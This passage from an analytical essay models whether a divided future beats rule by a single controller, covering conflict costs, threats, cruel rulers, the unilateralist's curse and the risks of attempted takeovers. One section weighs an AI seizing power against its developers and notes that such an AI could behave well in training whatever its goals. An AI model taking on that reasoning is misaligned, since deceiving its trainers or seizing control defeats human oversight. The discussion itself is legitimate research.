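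| 100 million | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 63% | 98% |

Under its assumptions, Forethought finds that adding powerholders helps up to about 10,000 and does harm beyond that. The earlier example, with one bodhisattva and one rival per 10,000 people, gives a similar result. Without destroyers, the future is worth 0.43 with 10,000 powerholders and 0.50 with 100,000. After the average loss to destroyers, these values fall to about 0.39 and 0.34.

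Both are still more than 3,000 times as good as one random ruler, whose future was worth 0.0001. In this example, destroyers are a reason to prefer thousands of powerholders to millions, but they don't come close to justifying a single ruler. The conclusion would change if each of the eight billion people could ruin everything, because the loss would then be almost total anywhere in Forethought's range.

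Forethought doubts that one actor could do this much damage. It thinks the most plausible route is that powerholders spread across space and one of them secretly sets off the destruction. But the others would probably foresee this danger, and they could refuse to let anyone leave the solar system without verifiable commitments not to cause such destruction.

An evaluator can account for this doubt by multiplying the loss by the probability that a lone destroyer could succeed. If that probability is 10%, the average loss with a million powerholders falls from 56% to about 6%. The same correction may not apply to a single ruler, because no other power could stop a ruler who was a destroyer. However, a single ruler is very unlikely to be a destroyer if d is as low as Forethought guesses.

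### What present-day conflict costs

An evaluator who doubts all these mechanisms could skip them and estimate directly how often bargaining succeeds. Suppose a fraction b of the powers' dealings go well and preserve their full value, while the rest go badly and preserve only a fraction f. The conflict loss is then

c = (1 − b)(1 − f).

If 90% of dealings go well and the others preserve half of their value, the loss is 5%. We have no good way to estimate either input for powers that don't exist yet. Using a single figure for b also obscures the difference between dealings among friends and among enemies.

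The closest available evidence is the cost of conflict today. *Trends in World Military Expenditure, 2025* (Liang, Tian, Lopes da Silva et al., 2026) reports that the world's governments spent $2,887 billion on their militaries in 2025, or 2.5% of world GDP. Spending rose for the eleventh year in a row, and by 41% over the decade.

The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Peace Index 2026* gives a much larger estimate of the cost of violence: $21.8 trillion in 2025, or 10.5% of world GDP. The estimate adjusts for price differences between countries and includes policing, homicide and suicide. It also counts direct spending twice, to allow for the benefits the money could have brought if spent more productively.

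A narrower total is closer to what c measures. Without the double counting, the institute's figures for military spending, veterans, refugees, conflict deaths, lost output, peacebuilding and peacekeeping add up to about $5.9 trillion, or 2.8% of world GDP. The burden is very uneven, and in the ten countries most affected by violence, the institute's broader measure averages 23.4% of GDP.

Today's military spending is far below most of the losses in the contest model. Two equal powers at m = 1 would spend 2.5% of their resources on arms if 95% of their output were secure. For spending to be that low with none of their output secure, m would have to be about 0.026, meaning that doubling a power's arms would hardly change its share. The real world doesn't consist of two equal powers, but the comparison suggests that states today either can't seize much of one another's wealth or gain little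 by trying, though new weapons could change both.

Even a perfect measurement of what conflict costs today would put no upper limit on future losses, because spending in a typical year is almost no guide to the risk of a rare war that destroys civilisation. If such a war had a 0.1% chance each year, most generations would never see one, but the chance of at least one within 1,000 years would be about 63%.

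How often bargaining succeeds can also change within a few decades. The Institute for Economics & Peace reports that 23% of conflicts involving states ended in a peace agreement in the 1970s, but only about 4% did in the 2010s. The share ending in victory also fell, from 49% to 9%, so many recent conflicts have ended with neither a deal nor a clear winner.

Today's costs don't put a lower limit on future losses either. Annual spending is a share of one year's output, while c is a share of the value of the whole future. Suppose rival powers spend half their resources on arms for the first 1% of their existence, then reach a lasting peace. If they use their resources evenly over time and the arms race does no permanent damage, the conflict loss is only 0.5%.

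## What if conflict produces harm as well as waste?

In the models so far, war and arming can at worst reduce a future's score to 0, because resources destroyed or spent on weapons are worth nothing. Carrying out a threat can push the score below 0, because the threatener takes resources that could have produced something good and uses them to make whatever the victim considers worst.

In Forethought's example, Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. She threatens to mistreat huge numbers of them unless Bob hands over resources, which she will spend on things he considers worthless. Whether he gives in or lets the animals suffer, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. In an ordinary trade, by contrast, both sides expect to gain.

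Alice could instead threaten to destroy something Bob values, or to stop doing something good. Forethought is less worried about these threats, because threatening to cause harm usually gives more leverage for the same resources. However, victims today have fewer legal remedies against someone who threatens to withhold a large benefit.

### When the victim pays

If Bob gives in, no animals suffer and no resources are wasted, but Alice gains control of resources that were Bob's. In the overlap model, successful extortion of the evaluator's allies lowers their power share w. If the allies start with a fifth of all resources and extortioners take half of that, w falls from 0.2 to 0.1. When other people's use of resources is worth nothing to the evaluator, the value of the divided world also falls from 0.2 to 0.1, as if conflict had destroyed half of it. With a value overlap of 0.5, it falls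 only from 0.60 to 0.55.

Forethought expects extortion to move resources away from people with the right moral view, because they may be less willing to threaten others. They could lose most of what they have even if nobody carries out a threat. This is a guess about character, and an evaluator with ruthless allies might expect w to rise instead. The evaluator loses nothing if the extortioner and the victim would have used the resources equally badly.

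### Why anyone would carry out a threat

Carrying out a threat uses up resources and comes too late to change the victim's decision. *Research priorities for preventing threats* points out that if the parties could predict each other perfectly, there might be no reason to carry one out. A threatener who foresaw compliance would never need to act, and one who foresaw refusal wouldn't make the threat. But a reader commented under the essay that a threatener could commit to the threat while deliberately avoiding information about how the victim will respond. The victim could commit to refusing in the same way. If both do so, the threatener carries out the threat.

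Threats can be worth making even if they usually fail. Suppose a power demands 10% of all resources and would need to use 1% of all resources to carry out its threat. It gains 10% if the victim gives in and loses 1% if the victim refuses, so if its values are linear in resources, it should make the threat whenever the chance that the victim gives in is above 1/11, or about 9%. If victims give in 20% of the time, carrying out threats uses an expected 0.8% of all resources.

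Better technology for making commitments could increase both trade and threats. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that groups could bind themselves, or even change their own values, so that they will produce things others consider bad if those others don't pay.

A policy of refusing all threats might reduce the number that are carried out if potential threateners knew about it in time. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2018) suggests another defence: an agent adds a "meaningless" goal to its values, hoping that threateners will target that goal instead. This would make threats that are carried out less harmful, but not necessarily rarer. It is still unclear whether threateners would believe that the agent cared about the new goal.

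### Adding harm to the model

Let e be the expected share of all resources that goes to executed threats. Let k be how bad a unit of those resources is, compared with how good a unit is in its best use. The resources spent on threats no longer produce anything good, and they do harm worth ke, so the divided world is worth

(1 − c − e)M − ke.

Setting this equal to S gives the break-even share of executed threats:

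e* = ((1 − c)M − S)/(M + k).

Suppose a peaceful divided world is worth 0.6 and a singleton 0.05. The last column shows the result if ordinary conflict also destroys a fifth of the divided world's value.

| Harm weight k | Break-even e with no other conflict loss | Break-even e with c = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 27% |
| 10 | 5.2% | 4.1% |
| 100 | 0.55% | 0.43% |

Without threats, conflict would have to destroy 92% of this divided world's value before the singleton was better. If harm weighs 100 times as much as good, the singleton is better once the powers spend about half a percent of their resources on executed threats. Because this share, e, is an expected value, a 5% chance that they spend a ninth of their resources this way would also be enough.

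Forethought gives a similar example in a footnote, where executed threats use 1% of all resources. If good and bad weigh equally, even the worst threats lower the value of the future by only 2 percentage points, one for the lost good and one for the harm. If bad things weigh 100 times as much, the future is certain to be worse than nothing. Consistent with this, the formula with M = 1 gives the future a score of 0.98 in the first case and −0.01 in the second.

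### How large is k?

The size of k is partly a moral question. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* (risks of suffering on a cosmic scale) describes several views that put special weight on suffering. Under some of them, an act that increases suffering is acceptable only if it also produces much more good, which corresponds to a large k. Others hold that no amount of good can make up for intense suffering. This makes k effectively infinite, so the evaluator should choose whichever future has less expected suffering.

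Another view in the guide, the Asymmetry, holds that creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one is at best neutral. On this view, happy lives in distant galaxies would add nothing to M, so the comparison would again depend mostly on harm.

The other part is practical. A classical utilitarian counts equal amounts of pleasure and pain equally, but might still use a k above 1 if pain takes fewer resources to produce. Carl Shulman has argued that pleasure and pain are equally energy-efficient. The philosopher Knutsson replies that this leaves out the resources needed to build the hardware and software. Even if the best possible machines produced as much pleasure as pain from the same energy, the machines for pain might take fewer resources to build or be easier to make.

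Threateners choose outcomes that their victims hate, but the evaluator may not mind those outcomes. Suppose one power threatens to cover a planet with statues that insult another power's god. If it goes ahead, a secular evaluator may lose only the stone, in which case k is 0 for that threat. A threat to create suffering, however, is bad by almost anyone's standard. The k in the formula is an average over all the threats that powers carry out, and an evaluator with unusual values might reasonably use a lower figure than the victims would.

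Cooperation might make threats more effective. A group gets more from a fixed budget by funding a good that all its members value. Forethought notes that a threatener could likewise target the whole group with something they all dislike. Forethought doesn't expect the group to end up worse off overall by the group's own standards. But someone who cares mainly about preventing harm would bear the risk of these threats without gaining as much from the shared goods.

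### Verdicts for different moral views

The formula assumes that good and bad both add up linearly. If evaluators cap the value of what humanity achieves, the result depends on whether they subtract the bad from the good before applying the cap (the joint count) or assess the two separately (the separate count).

Forethought compares a future with ten units of good and one of bad to a future with five units of good and none of bad. Suppose one unit of good is a utopia around one star, and x units of good are worth x/(1 + x), so a single utopia is worth half the upper limit. Suppose also that x units of bad are worth −x/(1 + x). The larger future scores 9/10 = 0.90 under the joint count but only 10/11 − 1/2 = 0.41 under the separate count. The smaller future scores 5/6 = 0.83 under both, so it ranks below the larger future under the joint count and above it under the separate count.

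Suppose the powers settle 10²² stars and spend 1% of their resources on executed threats, and that good and bad weigh equally. Under the joint count, the future scores almost 1 because the surplus of good is still very large. But under the separate count, good and bad both reach their limits and cancel out, so the score is about 0. Cutting the threats to a millionth of all resources would barely change this, because the bad would still fill the equivalent of 10¹⁶ star systems. A divided world can therefore score well under the separate count only if almost no threats are executed.

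The joint count has its own sharp threshold if bad things weigh more than good things. With k at 100, a future that spends 0.9% of its resources on threats still has a large surplus of good and scores almost 1. At 1%, the bad outweighs the good and the score falls far below 0.

Forethought assesses whether trade and compromise would lead to a mostly-great future, one with at least half of the attainable value, if carrying out threats uses a small but meaningful fraction of resources.

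| Is there a ceiling on good? | How good and bad combine | Further condition | Forethought's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Joint count | Bad doesn't weigh very heavily | Mostly-great future likely |
| Yes | Joint count | Bad weighs heavily | Unlikely |
| Yes | Separate count | Bad has a limit at least as large as the ceiling on good | Unlikely, with a value of zero at most |
| Yes | Separate count | Bad has no limit, or a much larger one | Unlikely, and probably worse than nothing |
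| No | Added up | Bad doesn't weigh heavily | Uncertain |
| No | Added up | Bad weighs heavily | Unlikely |

The "uncertain" verdict depends on whether the same resources can satisfy both the correct view and other common views, which Forethought thinks is unlikely for linear views. If society could prevent destructive threats, only views that set no upper limit on value would still fall short. Forethought concludes that preventing such threats is worth a lot of effort, even if it requires large sacrifices.

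It isn't clear that law could prevent threats, although *Research priorities for preventing threats* suggests that extortion may be rare today mainly because it is illegal. Forethought points out that courts also refuse to enforce some contracts made under duress, but that the law covers only a narrow range of threats. For example, Bob may lawfully ask Alice for money because he will otherwise be sad, even if his sadness distresses her. Current laws still permit some threats that would destroy value, which suggests that threats may be hard to define objectively. Powers with different values would also have to agree on a definition and keep enforcing it.

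MacAskill and Moorhouse say they have not studied threats in much depth, despite the topic's importance. They note that little has been written about it publicly, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them. Their verdicts are conditional on a "meaningful fraction" of resources going to threats, and they do not estimate how likely that is.

The verdicts also apply only to the divided world. A singleton might be even worse, and Forethought lists concentrated power as another obstacle to a mostly-great future.

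### A cruel controller

A singleton has no rivals to threaten it, but its ruler can still cause harm deliberately. In the two-outcome example, where the divided world was worth 0.48 after conflict and a good controller 0.9, a bad controller's future was worth 0.05 and the required chance of a good one was 51%. If a bad controller's future is worth −1 instead, the required chance is

(0.48 + 1)/(0.9 + 1) = 1.48/1.9, or about 78%.

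If it is worth −10, the required chance is 96%.

Bad controllers can average scores this low even if few of them are cruel. If k is 100, and 99 out of 100 bad controllers would produce a future worth 0.05 while the other would devote everything to harm, the average is about −0.95. A 1% chance of extreme cruelty can therefore affect the average more than everything else about the bad controllers.

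Executed threats lower the required chance, while a cruel controller raises it. In the table, k is 10 for the threats and the ordinary conflict loss stays at 20%.

| Resources spent on executed threats | Value of the divided world | Chance of a good controller needed if a bad one scores 0.05 | Chance needed if a bad one scores −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.48 | 51% | 78% |
| 2% | 0.27 | 26% | 67% |
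| 5% | −0.05 | below zero | 50% |

In the last row, the divided world has negative value, so an evaluator who is sure that a bad controller would only waste resources should accept any controller. An evaluator who fears that a bad controller would be cruel should still accept a controller only if it is at least as likely to be good as bad.

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, observe that highly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic dictators were involved in some of the greatest catastrophes in human history. They warn that such people could cause far more suffering with advanced technology.

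People who aren't sadists might also want to inflict suffering as punishment. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 1,084 people that included a question about creating a hell for evildoers if none exists. Between 11% and 14% of respondents in the US, the UK and Pakistan were in favour. Agreeing with a survey question has no consequences, and many of these respondents might hesitate if they had the power to do it. Still, the result suggests that support for this kind of cruelty extends beyond a tiny fringe.

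A ruler such as an AI could also do great harm through indifference. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of an interstellar civilisation that exploits huge numbers of digital minds for computing work. If an otherwise harmless ruler spent 1% of all resources on miserable minds, and k were 10, the future would score −0.05 instead of 0.05, making it worse than nothing.

### Which side the possibility of harm favours

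To compare the two sides, let x be the expected share of resources that a singleton would use harmfully, for whatever reason, and let S be its value without that harm. The singleton is then worth (1 − x)S − kx. If e now includes every harmful use of resources in the divided world, the break-even value is

e* = ((1 − c)M − S + x(S + k))/(M + k).

When M = 0.6, S = 0.05, k = 100 and there is no ordinary conflict loss, the break-even value of e, e*, is 0.55% if the singleton does no harm (x = 0), 1.5% if x is 1% and 5.5% if x is 5%. As k grows, e* approaches x, so an evaluator who considers harm overwhelmingly important should choose the future that devotes less to harm, regardless of how many value systems each future serves.

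Cruelty for its own sake doesn't clearly make a single ruler better or worse than a divided world. Suppose 12% of people would spend 1% of their resources on a hell. In a world divided equally among everyone, 0.12% of all resources would go to hells. A randomly chosen ruler would have a 12% chance of spending 1% on one, so the expected share is the same. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* makes the related point that a multipolar world could last indefinitely with fanatics in permanent control of part of it.

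The divided world and the random ruler aren't equivalent for every evaluator. An evaluator who uses the separate count with a limit on how bad things can get will consider one hell in a corner of the universe almost as bad as many. The divided world is nearly certain to contain one, but the random ruler has an 88% chance of creating none, so this evaluator should prefer the ruler. If bad things add up linearly without limit, the ruler has no such advantage.

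Real rulers wouldn't be chosen at random. Ruthless people are more likely to gain power, which would raise x. A divided world also gives people ways to prevent harm that they wouldn't have under a single ruler. Forethought suggests that if most people care little about digital minds, a minority that does care could bargain for better treatment of them, as long as this required little sacrifice from the majority. The subjects of an indifferent ruler may have nothing to bargain with. But rewarding people for stopping harm also gives others a reason to threaten it.

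Threats between powers count only against the divided world, but we have no estimate of how common they would be. The possibility of harm favours a singleton if the evaluator is confident that even a bad controller would do little harm and doubts that separate powers could prevent threats. With a k of 100, the evaluator must be very confident, because a 1% chance of a ruler who devotes everything to harm lowers expected value as much as executed threats that use up 1% of a divided world's resources. If the evaluator can't rule out such a ruler and expects threats to be rare, the possibility of harm favours division.

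## How likely is a good controller, and what does an attempt at control cost?

The chance of a good controller, p, depends on who seeks and wins control, not just on the share of good people in the population. If 10% of people share the evaluator's values, and each of the others is three times as likely to seek and win control, then p is 10/(10 + 3 × 90), or about 3.6%.

In general, if a fraction f of people share the evaluator's values and the others are t times as likely to end up in control, then

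p = f/(f + t(1 − f)).

| Share of good people (f) | t = 1 | t = 3 | t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 10% | 3.6% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 9% |
| 90% | 90% | 75% | 47% |

In the overlap model, if the evaluator's allies hold 10% of a divided world's resources (w = 0.1) and p is 3.6%, the break-even conflict loss is 64% when the evaluator places no value on other people's use of resources. It falls to 6% when the value overlap θ is 0.5.

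This assumes that selection affects only the singleton, but the leaders of separate states and companies also competed for their positions. *What is malevolence?* predicts that people in power, including those who control transformative AI, will be substantially more likely than the general population to behave malevolently. If the same selection reduced w to 3.6%, p would equal w and the break-even loss would be zero. Selection therefore counts against a singleton only to the extent that winning the whole world selects for worse people than winning part of it.

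### Who would try to take control

Forethought expects the most extreme concentrations of power to come from coups by small groups in leading AI laboratories, governments or both. Rulers have needed soldiers and workers, who could refuse to obey. MacAskill's *How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)* warns that AI could make human labour worthless and, in principle, let one person command the entire military and economy.

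Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* describes a corporate coup as hard to imagine in detail. The chief executive would need help from some of the staff who shape the AI's values and from security staff who would otherwise notice the changes. The essay compares this to a hospital chief executive persuading doctors to kill political enemies through deliberate medical errors. It describes a government coup as more worrying, but suggests the American public would have many chances to discover and stop one.

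People who attempt a coup probably won't be typical. Forethought argues that whether someone seizes power depends more on their respect for law, property and other people's freedom than on their long-term goals. If the evaluator's standard includes that respect, people who share that standard will rarely try to take over, and t will be high. But t could be much closer to 1 if the evaluator cares only about how a ruler would use distant galaxies, because a ruthless person might want much the same future as a scrupulous one.

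It could even be below 1. A reader of *How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)* suggested that an AI-enabled takeover might require less political manoeuvring and desire to dominate than past takeovers, and more technical foresight and appreciation of what is at stake. If the other 90% were only half as likely to gain control as the good 10%, p would be 18%. But the reader also thinks the average person has poor values, in which case a ruler no worse than average could still be a poor one.

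The controller might also be an AI that takes power against its developers' wishes. Forethought expects AIs to have better values than people on average, but is much less certain about what those values would be. A takeover would be strong evidence that the developers had failed to make the AI accept human control. Forethought thinks it would be weaker evidence about the AI's other values, because training could give an AI good aims without making it averse to seizing power. It therefore leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

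Several readers of Forethought's essay disagreed. One pointed out that a sufficiently capable AI would behave well in training whatever its goals were, because good behaviour earns rewards, so its behaviour would be little evidence of how it would rule. Another argued that the difficulty of giving AIs the right values affects both how likely a takeover is and how bad it would be. If so, an AI that takes over is probably one that training failed to give good aims. An evaluator shouldn't combine a p based on well-behaved AIs with a scenario that assumes training went wrong.

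### How large p might be

Forethought roughly estimates that between one person in four and one in a million would pursue the best values. It gets this range by multiplying guesses for three factors: commitment to doing good, the right way of reflecting, and the right initial intuitions. Suppose the factors are independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale. The median is then one person in 2,000, but the average is about one in 230, because a few optimistic combinations raise it. If the other inputs are fixed, expected value depends on the average, so an evaluator who needs a single number should use that.

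The estimate is for today's population, so selection could lower p further. But Forethought's standard is strict, and an evaluator who would be happy with any peaceful and prosperous future should use a much higher p.

How much this uncertainty matters depends on the value overlap, θ. If θ = 0, the singleton's value S equals p and could be anywhere from 0.000001 to 0.25. If θ = 0.3, S is between 0.30 and 0.475. An evaluator who believes that ordinary people's projects are worth a fair amount doesn't need a precise estimate of how many people have exactly the right values.

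Few people have published estimates of how good a future under one person or group would be, and those that exist rest on judgement. MacAskill's estimate that the future will achieve 5% to 10% of its potential, given survival, covers singletons and divided worlds together, but accepting it still limits how high S can be. If half of surviving futures are singletons and no future scores below 0, the average singleton is worth at most 0.2.

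Astral Codex Ten is more optimistic, saying that things would "probably go fine" even after most successful coups. Like Forethought, it expects a secure ruler to have little practical reason for cruelty, and it says most people aren't very sadistic. The essay also gives a 30% chance that something will permanently limit humanity's potential if the first AIs able to eliminate humanity don't. But that figure includes partly misaligned AIs, nuclear war and engineered pandemics as well as regimes with abhorrent values, so we can't use it as the chance that a ruler would be bad.

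This optimism is compatible with Forethought's low estimate. If a dictator left everyone on Earth safe and rich but ignored the other galaxies, someone who mainly wants people to live well would be satisfied, while a linear evaluator would score that future close to 0. The two essays' views of human nature differ less than their conclusions suggest, because a "fine" future is much easier to achieve than a near-best one.

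Astral Codex Ten also predicts that most people will end up beyond the dictator's reach as humanity spreads to the stars, because nothing travels faster than light. A reader of Forethought's essay similarly imagined a universe that is mostly pretty good, but worse near the dictator and worst where he can see it. Another reader asked why someone who craved power would let people settle those distant places when self-replicating probes could collect the resources for him.

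If settlers escaped the ruler's control, the world would no longer be a singleton. Its value would then depend on how well the independent settlements got on, so an evaluator who relies on this argument should include their conflicts in S.

### What power does to its holder

Ruling the world might change a person's values. People with roughly equal power depend on one another, which gives them an incentive to treat each other decently. A ruler who needs nobody's cooperation loses this incentive. An organisation with great power may also attract people who want to use that power for themselves.

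Forethought argues that outside pressure often changes beliefs as well as behaviour. For example, the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president announced a divine revelation after intense pressure from the US government. Most Mormons now disapprove of it. No outside power could put similar pressure on a single controller. But Forethought's examples also include religious conversion by conquest, so such pressure doesn't always improve people's values.

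Groups that suffered discrimination made progress partly by persuading, protesting and striking. Strikes would put little pressure on a ruler whose machines do all the work. But this kind of correction has limits in a divided world too. Forethought notes that chickens can't organise, and that people could design digital minds never to complain about their servitude. A singleton gives up less on questions like these, because those affected wouldn't protest in a divided world either.

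Flattery could make a ruler's judgement worse. Forethought describes a dictator surrounded by people who depend on him completely and won't argue forcefully for other values. A small group with a single ideology could have the same problem. Forethought thinks most of the benefit of having equals who disagree comes from going from one powerholder to between ten and a hundred, or from one uniform group to several. Even a coup by a laboratory and a government together might be better in this respect than a coup by either alone. But the powerholders would have to talk to one another to get this benefit, instead of retreating into circles of friends and flattering AIs.

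An honest AI adviser could give a ruler better criticism than any past dictator received. MacAskill wants AI advisers to encourage people to act on their better instincts, at least when the stakes are highest. But a ruler who controls the AI can decide how much criticism it offers.

When good controllers are rare, the chance that a bad one improves matters much more than the chance that a good one becomes corrupt. Suppose p is 3.6% when the controller takes power. If power corrupts half of the good controllers, p falls to 1.8%. If 10% of the other controllers come to share the evaluator's values instead, p rises to about 13%. If both happen, p still rises to about 11%.

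A reader of *How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)* suggested that a ruler wise enough to care about their own moral progress could use AI to set up new institutions to support it. The reader accepts that competition and scattered power have apparently been better for moral progress so far, but doubts that this will continue, because AI designed to persuade might replace human debate and so end moral progress even in a divided world.

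The reply depends on the ruler having an unusual motive. Forethought distinguishes between wanting to do whatever is best and wanting particular things that one believes are best. Someone with only the second kind of motive might want to help the poor, and would keep doing so even if they learned that something else was better. An institution for moral progress would be useful only to a ruler willing to act on its findings.

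Forethought's work on moral diversity gives a rough idea of how rare such rulers might be. It describes "superreflectors", people who would have their AIs build the strongest case for every known human value system and invent millions of new ones. Forethought guesses that between one person in 10 and one in 10,000 is a superreflector. A randomly chosen ruler would therefore have at most a 10% chance of being one, while a group of 10,000 randomly chosen powerholders would probably include at least one.

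Even a superreflector might not arrive at the evaluator's values. Forethought compares people today to walkers who have gone only ten metres from the same starting point. They are still close together, but slight differences in direction would leave them far apart after 100 miles. By this analogy, long reflection could move a ruler who starts with familiar values further from the evaluator's values.

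### Why the person who acts is probably too optimistic

Suppose ten AI companies could each try to take control, and all want only what is best for everyone. A world under any one of them would be worth 0.40, less than the divided world's 0.48 after losses to conflict. None of them knows this, and each makes its own estimate with a typical error (standard deviation) of 0.1.

If the errors are independent and normally distributed, each company has a 21% chance of wrongly concluding that its rule would be better than division. The chance that at least one of the ten makes this mistake is 91%. On average, the most optimistic company would put the value of its rule at about 0.55.

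Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be whoever most overestimated the item's value. They illustrate it with Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many others could have introduced wild rabbits, but it took only one person who thought they would do little harm.

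The curse doesn't require selfishness or biased estimates, but both would make it worse. People may also overestimate their chance of a successful takeover or underestimate the damage from a failed one. Whoever acts first is likely to have made several of these mistakes. If all ten companies rely on the same flawed analysis, however, having ten companies instead of one adds little danger, because their errors aren't independent.

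Bostrom and colleagues assume that an action has the same value whoever takes it, but the value of ruling the world depends on who rules. If one company would govern better than the others, its higher estimate of the value of taking control might be partly correct. But an outsider would struggle to tell this company from an overconfident one.

A rational group can avoid the curse if each member asks how good the action would be if everyone else had judged it less favourably. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the resulting thresholds for an action that is as likely to be good as bad, when the typical error in estimating its value is as large as the typical value. If that typical value is 1, each of two agents should act only if their own estimate exceeds 0.54, and each of four only if it exceeds 1. The agents could instead follow a majority vote, which does nearly as well in the model as knowing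 the true value.

The same reasoning applies when any one party can block an action. Suppose ten states must all agree to a world government that would be worth 0.56, compared with 0.48 for the divided world. With the same errors as before, each has a 21% chance of wrongly rejecting it, so there is a 91% chance that at least one does. The curse therefore makes seizures of control too common and unification by unanimous consent too rare.

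*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that history doesn't support the case against acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues, who made that case, acknowledge that much progress came from dissidents whom most of their contemporaries opposed. They also discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, though most people with access to the documents presumably thought leaking them would be wrong.

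Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that if earlier societies were too deferential, the curse could have moved them closer to the right amount of independent action. The objection is also weaker for takeovers than for leaks and new ideas, because a successful singleton could prevent anyone else from correcting its mistake. After Ellsberg's leak, by contrast, the public could debate what he had revealed and the government could change its policy.

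### The cost of trying and failing

The simplest model left out the cost of taking control, including the damage that a failed attempt could do to the divided world.

Let V stand for (1 − c)M, the value of the divided world after ordinary conflict. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability s, and that failure destroys a further fraction L of the divided world's value. The attempt is worthwhile if

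sS + (1 − s)(1 − L)V > V.

Solving for S gives

S > V × (1 − (1 − s)(1 − L))/s.

The factor after V simplifies to 1 + L(1 − s)/s, so the singleton must beat the divided world by a margin equal to the damage from failure times the odds against success.

| Chance of success (s) | L = 0.1 | L = 0.5 | L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.4 | 3 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.025 | 1.125 | 1.25 |

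If failure would do no further damage (L = 0), the factor is 1 no matter how unlikely success is.

The factor can greatly change how confident an evaluator needs to be that the controller will be good. In the earlier two-outcome example, the divided world was worth 0.48 after conflict, a good controller 0.9 and a bad one 0.05, so the required chance of a good controller was 51%. With s = 0.8 and L = 0.5, the singleton must be worth 0.54, which raises the required chance to 58%. If L stays at 0.5 and s falls to 0.5, the singleton must be worth 0.72, and the required chance rises to 79%. At s = 0.2, the singleton would have to be worth 1.44, which is impossible on a scale where the best future scores 1.

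These figures assume that a successful takeover does no damage. If it destroyed a fifth of the singleton's value, the required S would rise by a quarter. With s and L both at 0.5, a singleton would then need to be worth 1.875 times as much as the divided world before subtracting that damage. The risk of a cruel ruler, whose rule could be worth less than nothing, is a further reason to require a high chance of finding a good controller before anyone attempts a takeover.

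Would-be rulers can justify an attempt at control much more easily than outsiders can, because they score their own rule at 1. Suppose a power values resources linearly, holds a fifth of them, places no value on what others do, and loses a tenth of its share's value to conflict. The divided world is worth 0.18 to it, so an attempt with a 20% chance of success is worthwhile even if failure would destroy everything. If value instead grows with the square root of resources, the divided world is worth about 0.40 to it, and it would need at least a 40% chance of success to take the same risk. An outsider who expects the ruler's control to be worth less than the divided world should oppose the attempt even if it is certain to succeed.

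Someone considering an attempt may argue that a rival will take over if they don't. Suppose the chance of this is 50% and the rival's rule would be worth 0.05. The expected value of waiting then falls from 0.48 to about 0.27. If s and L are both 0.5 and failure halves this lower value, the required S falls from 0.72 to 0.40.

But the rival can use the same argument, which makes both attempts more likely. Astral Codex Ten warns that countries about to lose the AI race might be tempted to use nuclear weapons against those about to win, so an attempt to get ahead of a rival could start a war. If competition reduced each side's chance of success to 20%, the required S would rise to about 0.80, which is higher than when nobody else was trying.

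## Can an enforced settlement beat both options?

The models so far compare a multipolar future, which has many value systems and no common enforcer, with a singleton, which has one enforcer and one set of values. But who keeps the peace can be separated from whose values direct the resources. In an enforced settlement, a common authority would stop the powers from fighting, while each power kept its share of the resources and used it as it liked.

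Such an authority may itself be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, even if it leaves most decisions to others. But S has stood for singletons whose controllers decide how to use everything, so an evaluator who expects little from those controllers can still want a single enforcer.

Let t now stand for the fraction of resources that the authority uses up, and c′ for the conflict loss that remains despite it. For an evaluator with linear values, the settlement is worth

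(1 − t)(1 − c′)M,

and it is the best of the three options if this exceeds both S and (1 − c)M. With M = 0.6, c = 0.3, S = 0.3, and t and c′ both at 0.05, the settlement is worth about 0.54, the unenforced division 0.42 and the singleton 0.30.

In this example, the authority and the remaining conflict together use up 9.75% of M. The settlement beats the unenforced division if the actual conflict loss c exceeds that figure, and it beats the singleton if the break-even conflict loss c* does. Here c is 30% and c* is 50%, so the settlement beats both alternatives. It would lose to the singleton in the earlier overlap example, where c* was only 8%, because an evaluator who is nearly indifferent about who rules has little reason to accept a 9.75% loss to avoid a singleton.

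The authority can be expensive and still worth having. It beats the unenforced division as long as

t < (c − c′)/(1 − c′),

which is about 26% in the example. If it prevented only half of the conflict loss, so that c′ was 15%, it could still use up almost 18% of all resources.

### What a ruler takes in place of conflict

Economists have studied a harsher version of this choice, where the only available enforcer is a ruler who wants as much as possible for himself. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) discusses Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed his territory heavily but also suppressed bandits. Most people there apparently preferred him to the bandits. Olson argues that roving bandits have no reason to leave anything behind, so people stop producing things that bandits would take. A "stationary bandit", who will tax the same people again next year,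 gains by leaving them a reason to work and by keeping other thieves away.

Such a ruler sets the tax rate that raises the most revenue. If each percentage point of tax reduces output by one percentage point of its potential, that rate is 50%. Output then falls to half its potential, and the ruler and the subjects each get a quarter of potential output. The subjects are better off than in anarchy if they would have lost more than 75% of potential output there. For an evaluator who values the ruler's spending as highly as the subjects' own, the threshold is only 50%, because the ruler's quarter is transferred rather than wasted.

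McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, prove that a ruling majority whose members earn market incomes takes less than an autocrat would, because high taxes also shrink those incomes. In the example above, a majority that earns a fraction F of market income, and keeps all the tax, chooses the tax rate T that maximises

T(1 − T) + F(1 − T)²,

which is its tax revenue plus its members' income after tax. The best rate for the majority is (1 − 2F)/(2(1 − F)). This is 33% if the majority earns a quarter of all income, and zero if it earns half.

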